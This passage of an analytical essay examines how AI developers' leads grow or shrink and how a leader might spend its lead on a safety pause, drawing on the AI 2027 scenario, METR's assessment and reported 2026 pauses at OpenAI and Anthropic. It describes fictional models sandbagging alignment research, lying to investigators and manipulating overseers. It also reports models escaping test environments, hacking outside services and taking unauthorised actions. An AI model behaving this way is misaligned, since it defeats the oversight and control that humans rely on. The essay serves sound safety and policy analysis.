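The measured lag of six to eight months fits the fastest rate best. But the tenfold difference is in companies' total spending on compute, and a follower can put a larger share of its smaller budget into one training run. If the follower used a fifth as much compute as the leader for that run, 20-fold progress a year would be enough to match the leader's result in about six and a half months.

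### Stealing the weights

A trailing developer can catch up by stealing a finished model instead of paying to train one. In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027 with the help of an insider. Chinese spies have been inside the company for years, and copying the weights takes less than two hours. The theft gives DeepCent, a Chinese developer, a system that has been tripling the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms.

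By August DeepCent is two months behind, compared with about six in the middle of 2026. But it is moving at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%. At that pace it would need about four months to reach OpenBrain's August level. DeepCent's chips are also worse on average and of several kinds, which makes them hard to use together. The stolen model helps fix most of these problems within about a month, but DeepCent is still short of chips.

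Stolen weights also go out of date. By March OpenBrain has a better system, Agent-3, and DeepCent has to train its own successors to the stolen Agent-2. The theft is hard to repeat. OpenBrain closes most of its data centres' fast connections to the outside, so copying Agent-3 the same way would take more than three months.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than model weights because a person can remember them. In AI 2027, a spy keeps passing them to Beijing until the American government starts wiretapping OpenBrain's employees in August. By then DeepCent knows the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, but it still needs the chips to build them.

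This account of a theft is speculative, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the details. A trailing developer that steals a model can skip the work needed to reach that model's level. How fast it progresses afterwards depends on its compute.

### Computing power and export controls

Compute is probably the main thing holding trailing developers back, because they need it to use almost everything else they obtain. They need it to run experiments, train models and serve customers.

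Trailing developers may also gain less from the same ideas if they have less compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements helped more at larger amounts of compute. In one comparison that Epoch cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

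A large supply of chips isn't enough, as xAI's Grok 4 showed. But Epoch guesses in its newsletter that the capability gap between American and Chinese developers has stayed about the same because the compute gap has too. The evidence is limited because there isn't much data on companies' total compute.

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers can smuggle these chips, rent them through cloud companies abroad or use Chinese ones instead. *AI 2027* assumed that China would add the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in the year to mid-2026: 800,000 from Huawei, 450,000 through smuggling and 250,000 from legal imports. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei chips, but American officials claim that the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia ones. DeepSeek's report on V4 doesn't identify the training chips, though its report on V3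 did.

Distillation weakens controls on advanced chips by letting a developer benefit from computing that someone else paid for. Anthropic argues that the controls also limit distillation, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Both effects are probably real. Even so, the American government announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026.

According to Epoch's newsletter, the gap between the United States and China probably won't narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, the gap will depend on how quickly China improves its own chips. Export controls don't affect the trailing American companies, which are limited by money and by how fast they can build data centres.

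### What would make the gaps wider

Leaders could publish less and show less of how their models work. Google now hides its Gemini models' reasoning from users, probably to prevent distillation. Followers could become more secretive too. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its base models, the other Chinese developers would have to train their own. But releasing a product would still show competitors that such a product can be built.

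Better security would make theft harder and distillation more expensive, but it would have some drawbacks for the leader. Anthropic, for example, turned down significant revenue from distillers, and its filters block a small number of legitimate requests.

A leader could also keep its best models to itself. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 when it is built, and it later sells a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3, so rivals could distil only the weaker model. Lambert doubts that real companies will stop selling API access to their models, because it is too central to their business.

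Rising training costs may matter most. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and Chinese developers may not be able to keep up. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 20-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's model in about nine months, and one with a thirtieth in nearly fourteen. The leader can also use its extra chips to run AI systems that do research, which Epoch AI expects to become a much bigger advantage within a few years.

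## What a lead is worth once AI does the research

A six-month lead amounts to about six months of progress when people do the research, but it may amount to years of progress at that human pace when AI systems do much of the work.

### OpenBrain's lead, date by date

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a research multiplier at most stages of the story, and at some of them it also gives the distance to rivals:

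| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's research multiplier | Its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | not given | other companies 3–9 months behind |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | not given |
| Mid-2026 | not given | DeepCent about 6 months behind |
| January 2027 | 3 | not given |
| March 2027 | 4 | not given |
| June 2027 | 10 | not given |
| July 2027 | not given | trailing American companies about 6 months behind |
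| August 2027 | 25 | DeepCent 2 months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 | DeepCent still 2 months behind |

The July figure is based on the models that the trailing American companies release that month, which come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. That lag of about six months is still within the range of those companies' lags in late 2025.

But those six months now represent much more progress than they used to. In mid-2026, DeepCent was six months behind and had about 9 months of ordinary algorithmic progress to make up, because OpenBrain had been working at 1.5 times normal speed. In July 2027, the American companies have about 28 months to make up, if OpenBrain worked at 3 times normal speed in January and February, 4 times from March to May and 10 times in June. The total is probably a little higher, since the multiplier presumably rises between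 those dates.

The multiplier doesn't speed up the half of progress that comes from adding compute, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold. Counted that way, the two gaps are 7.5 and 17 months of ordinary progress. The trailing companies also have AI help, and with a multiplier of 4 they would need seven months to do 28 months of algorithmic research.

### A worked example

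In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind and has a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25, partly because it has half as much compute. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose OpenBrain averaged 15 times normal speed over the last two months, and both companies then keep their August speeds:

gap in August = 2 months × 15 = 30 months of ordinary algorithmic progress

DeepCent's catch-up time = 30 ÷ 10 = 3 months

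OpenBrain's progress during those 3 months = 3 × 25 = 75 months

DeepCent's new catch-up time = 75 ÷ 10 = 7.5 months

In November DeepCent reaches the level OpenBrain had in August, so it is three months behind. Its catch-up time has grown from three months to 7.5, even though it did two and a half years' worth of research in between.

In August, DeepCent would need three months to reach OpenBrain's current level. It moves at half OpenBrain's August speed, so it would need four months if OpenBrain had kept up that speed for the last two months, but OpenBrain was slower for most of that time.

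The example underestimates how fast DeepCent can do research. By November DeepCent has AIs as good as the ones that gave OpenBrain a multiplier of 25, which should speed up its research too. With the same multiplier, DeepCent would cover the 75 months in three months and its lag would stay at three. It has fewer chips to run the AIs and test their ideas, so its multiplier would probably be lower. The catch-up time in November is therefore between 3 and 7.5 months.

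Two developers with the same staff, chips and methods would go through the same stages a few months apart, and the lag in months wouldn't change however fast they both accelerated. The lag grows only if the follower gets less research out of AI of the same quality, usually because it has less compute. *AI 2027* predicts that DeepCent's lag will grow for this reason, but still puts it at two months in October, when OpenBrain is deciding whether to pause. At the speeds in the example, the lag would be about 2.7 months by then.

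### How a small lead could grow

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls.

Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next one easier to find, but in most industries they make it harder. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps find further improvements. The sum of the two effects is E, the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if E is above 1.

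The same threshold determines whether a technical advantage grows between two developers with equal staff and chips. If the leader's algorithms are 10% more efficient, it must find improvements 10% faster to keep that advantage. When E is 1.2, it finds them about 12% faster and the advantage grows. When E is 0.8, it finds them only about 8% faster and the advantage shrinks. The lag in months is the same in both cases, but each month of lag corresponds to a larger technical advantage in the first.

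Real developers aren't equal, and some of their differences reinforce themselves. A more capable model earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which help train a better model. The leader can also keep its best research AI to itself. The think tank IFP warns that automation inside a leading company could widen the gap between the models it uses internally and the models available to everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues think that a small gap in technical skill between developers could lead to a large gap in capabilities.

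### What could keep a lead small

A shortage of compute can slow the leader down. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast, yet its research goes only 4 times as fast. By September a year passes for its AIs every week, and its research goes only about 50 times as fast because the AIs don't have enough chips for their experiments.

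This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step limits how much you gain from speeding up the others. If a quarter of the work can't go any faster, the whole can never go more than four times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing more of the code.

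A shortage of compute limits how fast the leader can pull away, but it doesn't help a follower that has fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, the developer with the most chips keeps its advantage even when everyone's AI is equally good.

Diminishing returns help followers. *AI 2027* gives the example of a research multiplier of 100. If the cost of training a model like GPT-4 had been halving every year, it would now halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times before progress levelled off. A leader at that plateau has to wait for a new idea or more chips, and its rivals can catch up in the meantime.

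The plateau could come sooner if AI is good at only some parts of the research. If training a model has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI eliminates almost all the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this, with AI contributing most where checking whether an idea works takes few resources.

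The leader's ideas can also leak. At the August speeds, DeepCent would have to learn 15 months' worth of OpenBrain's progress every month to stop the gap from growing. That is 60% of OpenBrain's discoveries, assuming DeepCent wouldn't have made any of them itself. A few spies or conversations at parties might not be enough, though a lot could leak through published papers and new employees.

Anthropic evidently thinks its knowledge would help its rivals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company removed the explanation of its recent speed-up from an outside report on its research, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision by warning against "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". With secrecy like that, leaks would do less to help trailing developers catch up.

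### How much faster research was in 2026

The best evidence on real research speeds comes from Anthropic. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI R&D work its models do. Claude leads a piece of work if it does the work while people supervise. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that share for August. Anthropic put it at under 1% in February. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) notes that Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

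The share of research work that Claude leads doesn't directly determine how much faster research goes. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time, and Claude did nothing for the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the rest, but the index doesn't measure how much that help speeds up the work.

Asking the staff doesn't settle it either. In May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised the research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR considered the staff survey behind that section weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automates it. In July a note on METR's website argued that Anthropic's researchers were plausibly already more than twice as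 productive with AI. But a researcher's productivity can double without the company's progress doubling, because the researcher still has to wait for experiments.

The most direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

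That conclusion rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other analyses. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

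Press accounts differ on METR's overall range. Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) gives it as 1.5 to 2.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) as 1.3 to 3.

METR's result may be consistent with what Anthropic wrote in August, though it appears to contradict it. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than double.

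These figures give a rough research multiplier. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so the speed-up has to come from better methods. If methods normally account for half of progress, they would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The 95% interval converts to a range of 1.8 to 3.9. In *AI 2027*, the best version of Agent-1 doubles the speed of research on algorithms, and Agent-2 triples it in January 2027. If METR is right, Anthropic was therefore roughly on the scenario's schedule in October 2026.

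There are good reasons to doubt the exact number. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Employees' guesses in informal Slack polls ran as high as 12 times faster, but METR gave them very little weight.

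### Whether the loop sustains itself

METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's research, which doesn't settle whether the acceleration can feed itself. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues tested their condition against public data in September. In its usable form, the condition is

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

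They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had each roughly tripled every year. They set the last term at 6.5, the number of points the Epoch index rises each time a model's training compute grows about 2.7-fold. The middle term then has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, so one extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

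The estimated rise in productivity is about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them 4 times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when Claude had almost no effect on their productivity. The estimate spreads the fourfold increase over those 16 points, with compounding. Cunningham and colleagues think 4 is probably too high, and conclude that the loop isn't sustaining itself yet but is getting stronger.

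That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed return to research. The threefold yearly improvement covers only pre-training. Epoch's best guess for all training is 10-fold. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. But if Claude only doubled the engineers' productivity, the increase per point would be about 4%, and the loop would be too weak under either assumption. Public data isn't enough to determine which of these cases is correct.

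METR didn't see anything in algorithms, compute or data that would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that judgement, though, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Whether leads have widened yet

If Anthropic had really moved at 1.9 times its old speed for a year while a rival that started level with it didn't speed up, the rival would now be almost six months behind. A gap that size should show up in public comparisons, but so far it mostly hasn't.

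IFP points out that Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new and steeper trend. Both findings could be true, because Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, and Anthropic was behind OpenAI on that index until at least late May. A speed-up at Anthropic would not have changed Epoch's trend until Anthropic passed OpenAI.

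Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic might be starting an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute could have explained it. METR's data make that explanation less likely.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the top American companies were converging. In March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, so voters would prefer its model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one had grown, but only from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%. Voters judging everyday answers may not notice a difference in research ability,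 and the comparison predates most of the speed-up that METR measured.

Lags behind the frontier haven't clearly grown either, since the larger gaps that appeared in the autumn come partly from new tests.

There is good evidence that AI has sped up research at one leading company, but little evidence that it has widened anyone's lead. One possible reason is that competitors are speeding up too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If both companies are accelerating at a similar rate, the lead between them could stay at two or three months while the amount of progress it represents doubles.

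## How a leader can spend its lead on a pause

A developer's lead limits how long it can pause and still be in front. The developer can use that time to make its systems safe.

### How long a leader can stop

A leader that stops completely can pause for its nearest rival's catch-up time without losing first place. But it can only estimate that time, so it also needs a reserve in case it's wrong about the rival:

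usable pause = nearest rival's catch-up time − reserve for error

Suppose the leader scores 60 on an index, its nearest rival's best released model scores 50, and the rival has been gaining 2 points a month. The rival seems to need five months to catch up. But it may already have an unreleased model that scores 52, and it may have sped up to 2.5 points a month, in which case it needs only 8 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2 months. To allow for both possibilities, the leader has to keep 1.8 of its five months in reserve.

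Both mistakes are easy to make. OpenAI announced its o3 model 117 days before releasing it. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with access that competitors don't get, working out how much the company had sped up.

The leader can also slow down instead of stopping. If it normally gains 2 points a month and slows to 1, a rival gaining 2 points a month takes ten months to close a 10-point gap, compared with five if the leader stops. Either way, the leader gives up 10 points of progress. A safety measure that permanently slowed the leader by 10% would use up the same lead in 50 months.

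The leader can use the time to test its models, for example by putting them in staged situations where they appear able to misbehave without being caught. It can retrain or replace a model that fails. It can also do alignment research, which aims to give AI systems the goals their developers intended.

The formula assumes that the leader resumes from where it stopped. But a leader that finds its best model is misaligned may have to go back to a weaker one, which would leave it less time to fix the problem than the formula gives. If the leader in the example falls back from 60 to 56, the rival with the hidden model catches up in 1.6 months instead of 3.2.

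### Greenblatt's five plans

How much time a developer gets also depends on who is willing to act. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out five situations, in order of decreasing political will:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, cooperating internationally | about 10 years |
| B | The American government | 1–3 years |
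| C | The leading company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited compute | almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | none |

Ryan Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which works out Plan A in detail. The ten years come from everyone slowing down, so nobody needs a ten-year lead. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo describes the plan as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, partly to give people time to solve alignment.

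Plan C is the only plan in which the leader mostly spends the lead it already has. Greenblatt's range for that lead, 2 to 9 months, is close to the 3 to 9 months in *AI 2027*. In May 2026 the top American company's measured lead was a little under three months, near the bottom of Greenblatt's range, before subtracting the reserve the leader would keep.

Plan B would probably require the US government to slow China down as well as control its own companies. If the government stopped every trailing American developer, the leader's nearest rivals would be the Chinese developers, which were about six to eight months behind in the first half of 2026. Plan B needs a lead of one to three years. Consistent with this, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's alignment roadmap, a rough draft that accompanies *AI 2040*, classifies a government that is willing to regulate its own companies but not to sabotage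 China as a case of Plan C.

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and they don't isolate the effect of time. A world with enough political will for Plan A would probably also be more careful in other ways, so a company couldn't expect to reduce the risk that much just by gaining more time. Greenblatt thinks that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the people inside AI companies matter most.

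### Pausing early or waiting

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap assumes a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. It recommends that the company keep advancing its AI systems until they are capable enough to run AI development and safety research themselves, if people could trust them to. The roadmap then has the company stop making the systems more capable and spend most of its lead on making them trustworthy.

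Greenblatt and Larsen recommend that the company keep some of its lead even then. Once the AIs are in charge, they will have to build safe successors, and they can't do that carefully if a rival is about to pass them. The company needs to budget for this in addition to its reserve for error.

The argument for delaying a pause is that more capable AIs can do more of the safety research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research multiplier is 3 in January 2027 and 25 in August. A two-month pause would therefore allow about six months of research at the ordinary human pace if it began in January, and about 50 months if it began in August.

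That comparison probably makes a late pause look better than it is. A research multiplier measures progress on making AI more capable, where an experiment usually shows whether an idea worked. It's harder to tell whether an alignment method worked, because a model that only pretends to have good goals can pass the same tests as one that has them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has perhaps ten alignment researchers inside its secure project and many copies of Agent-3 to run experiments for them. The humans are the bottleneck, since they can't rely on Agent-3 to tell a real solution from one that only looks good.

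A more capable system may also have a reason to do the work badly. Agent-4, for example, deliberately underperforms on the alignment research that might expose it. A leader that waits therefore gets more help but has less reason to trust it. Similarly, according to the roadmap, smarter AIs above a certain level wouldn't speed up the safety research much, because people would have to hold them back until they understood what the AIs had done.

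Waiting also makes sense only if the company can keep its AIs under control until the threshold, with monitoring and restrictions that work even on a misaligned system. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some extra risk of losing control before the threshold because waiting leaves the company more time at the threshold. They think stopping earlier may be better if the company's controls would fail before then.

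A large lead makes the choice easier, because under the roadmap a company that is far ahead can pause before the threshold and still have enough time to pause again once it gets there. If the pause at the threshold needed to last six months, for example, a company with a usable lead of twelve months could also pause for six months beforehand, while a company with a three-month lead would already be short. Greenblatt and Larsen think such a large lead is unlikely in the situation they wrote the roadmap for.

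They also consider a case where security is so bad that Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods. The Americans then lose almost none of their lead by slowing down early, because their followers slow down too.

One practical objection to saving a lead for later is that the company may lose it in the meantime. A company that plans to pause a year from now is betting that it will still be ahead, but in Epoch's records, a model that took first place kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

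The budget is a limit only for a company that insists on staying first. The roadmap discusses a leader that pauses, lets others overtake it, puts everything into safety research and gives the results to whoever is ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen find it plausible that a responsible leader should do this, but they doubt a chief executive would agree and worry that competitors wouldn't use the results properly. They also think the most likely outcome of their own plan, with 1 to 12 months to work with, is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI.

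### The vote at OpenBrain

The two endings of *AI 2027* split over whether to pause. In September 2027, Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 has been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to, but these tools give false alarms too.

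OpenBrain's safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. The company's leadership is interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials.

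Those who want to stop argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the project now depends on Agent-4, and that trusting it creates a serious chance of AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. The United States could slow down and keep its lead only if the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring for Agent-4 while the company continues at almost full speed.

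In AI 2027, both sides of the debate over pausing use the two-month figure, which measures how far the trailing developer is behind. Catching up would probably take a little longer. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the evidence justifies spending any of the lead. A short pause could help with this, since more testing would show whether the warnings were real. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, it learns within about a month that Agent-4 is misaligned, so two months is enough time to discover the problem, even if it isn't enough to fix it.

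### The lead that OpenBrain doesn't use

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4.

By November OpenBrain leads DeepCent by three months, half again as much as in October, so it has more time for a pause. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they're winning. The committee has also become harder to alarm, because Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people and lets only reassuring evidence reach it. Nobody in charge sees a reason to pause, and in this ending the AIs go on to kill almost everyone by 2030.

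The story shows one way that saving a lead for a pause can fail. The leader needs trustworthy evidence to know when to pause, and that evidence can come from the same system it might need to pause. Because the story's events are invented, they aren't evidence that a pause would have worked.

### How the slowdown gets paid for

In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. It brings in dozens of outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise about fivefold, and questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about their earlier work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. After the researchers catch them lying, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

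OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, which does its reasoning in English so that people can follow it. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without being noticed. It's also much less useful than Agent-4 for research:

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4, with a multiplier of 50 | 2 months behind |
| October 2027 | shuts down Agent-4, which had reached 70, and trains Safer-1, with a multiplier of 20 | still racing ahead |
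| November 2027 | takes over most of its American rivals' compute | closing the gap |
| December 2027 | about level with DeepCent | about level with OpenBrain |
| January 2028 | has Safer-2, its first aligned model of the series | adopts a quick alignment method |
| February 2028 | Safer-3, with a multiplier of 200 | DeepCent-1, with a multiplier of 150 |

OpenBrain uses up its two-month lead in roughly two months, but doesn't have an aligned model until January, after the lead is gone. The lead is long enough to catch Agent-4 and replace it with a model that people can monitor, but not long enough to produce an aligned one.

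OpenBrain makes up the shortfall with other companies' chips. The White House had drawn up a contingency plan for this in August, using the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry. In November the President effectively shuts down the projects of the five largest trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders agree in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has about 10%.

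This raises OpenBrain's compute from twice DeepCent's to five times. OpenBrain doesn't get back the time it spent, but it can now move faster. By February its research multiplier is 200 against DeepCent's 150, so each month it does about 50 more months of ordinary algorithmic research than DeepCent. It also starts using cyberattacks that slow Chinese progress by 40%.

Five times the compute would raise the multiplier by only a third, and the merger wouldn't include DeepCent, OpenBrain's nearest rival. A merger would do much more in Steven Veld's variation on *AI 2027*, written for the AI Futures Project, where two American companies are one month behind OpenBrain and DeepCent is more than six months behind. Without a merger, OpenBrain would use up its whole lead during October. Merging with those two companies would leave its nearest rival more than six months behind, so OpenBrain could pause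 for several times as long.

A government can't count on this working, because the President has to act within weeks, the trailing companies have to go along with it, and the alignment research has to succeed in about three months. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider their technical assumptions in this ending optimistic, and they don't recommend it as a plan. Merging the companies works only once, and it gives one committee a great deal of power, which some of its members think about using to take over the world.

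### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic has made its willingness to pause depend on having a lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pausing training if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety measures. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3, which FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* describes as a nonbinding framework. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

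A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, and Fortune (2026) reported that people at the AI companies wanted the government to step in for this reason. If a lead is seen as a budget of time that a company can spend on a pause, a company with no lead has no time to spend, and pausing would only change who builds the dangerous system.

But the condition looks weak when you apply it to the leads in 2026. Anthropic was never first on Epoch's index between August 2025 and late May 2026, so the condition wouldn't have supported a pause at any point then, however dangerous its models were. On CAISI's hacking test, ExploitBench, though, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Whether Anthropic had a significant lead in the spring therefore depends on which measure you use.

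It also matters who decides. Outsiders can't see companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic can't see its rivals'. Uncertainty about a rival is a good reason to keep part of a lead in reserve, but under this condition it is also a reason not to pause at all. If every company followed the same rule in a race as close as the one in 2026, probably none would ever have to pause.

Requiring a minimum lead before pausing is also cruder than matching the length of the pause to the lead. A company that is a few weeks ahead can't pause for three months and keep its lead, but it may well be able to pause for two weeks. Anthropic seems to accept this in practice, since it has paused some work without a clear lead over OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had paused parts of its work after its models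 took unauthorised actions during cyber tests, and had since resumed most of it under new safeguards.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence so far of what a company near the front loses by stopping. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI responded by cutting off its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It resumed some of that work fairly quickly under tighter controls.

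The company then found early evidence that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have critical cyber capabilities, and paused some of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model's development specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August.

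OpenAI spent most of the time on security. It isolated the environments where models run code, cut more of them off from the internet and attacked its own systems to find weaknesses. It also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity.

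After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But OpenAI had reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August many of its research jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. It didn't say how much research time it lost, so outsiders can't tell how much of its lead the pause used up.

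In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that frontier training now runs without internet access and that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

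The two pauses add up to about 25 days. In late May OpenAI was 84 days ahead of Google DeepMind and Anthropic on Epoch's index, so a complete 25-day standstill would have used up about 30% of that lead. In August OpenAI probably lost less of its lead than the length of the pause, because it kept doing smaller training runs. It's unclear how large the lead was by then.

OpenAI's rivals didn't pause when it did. During OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic claimed that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's partial pause became public less than two weeks later. Axios emphasised in both reports that neither company was stopping and that both preferred to call it "pacing".

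These pauses were long enough to repair software and tighten security, which is a much smaller job than OpenBrain's. They are good evidence that a company with a lead of weeks or a few months can stop some of its training for a week or two and still compete, but not that it could stop for the three months or more it might need to replace a misaligned model. Around the time of Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

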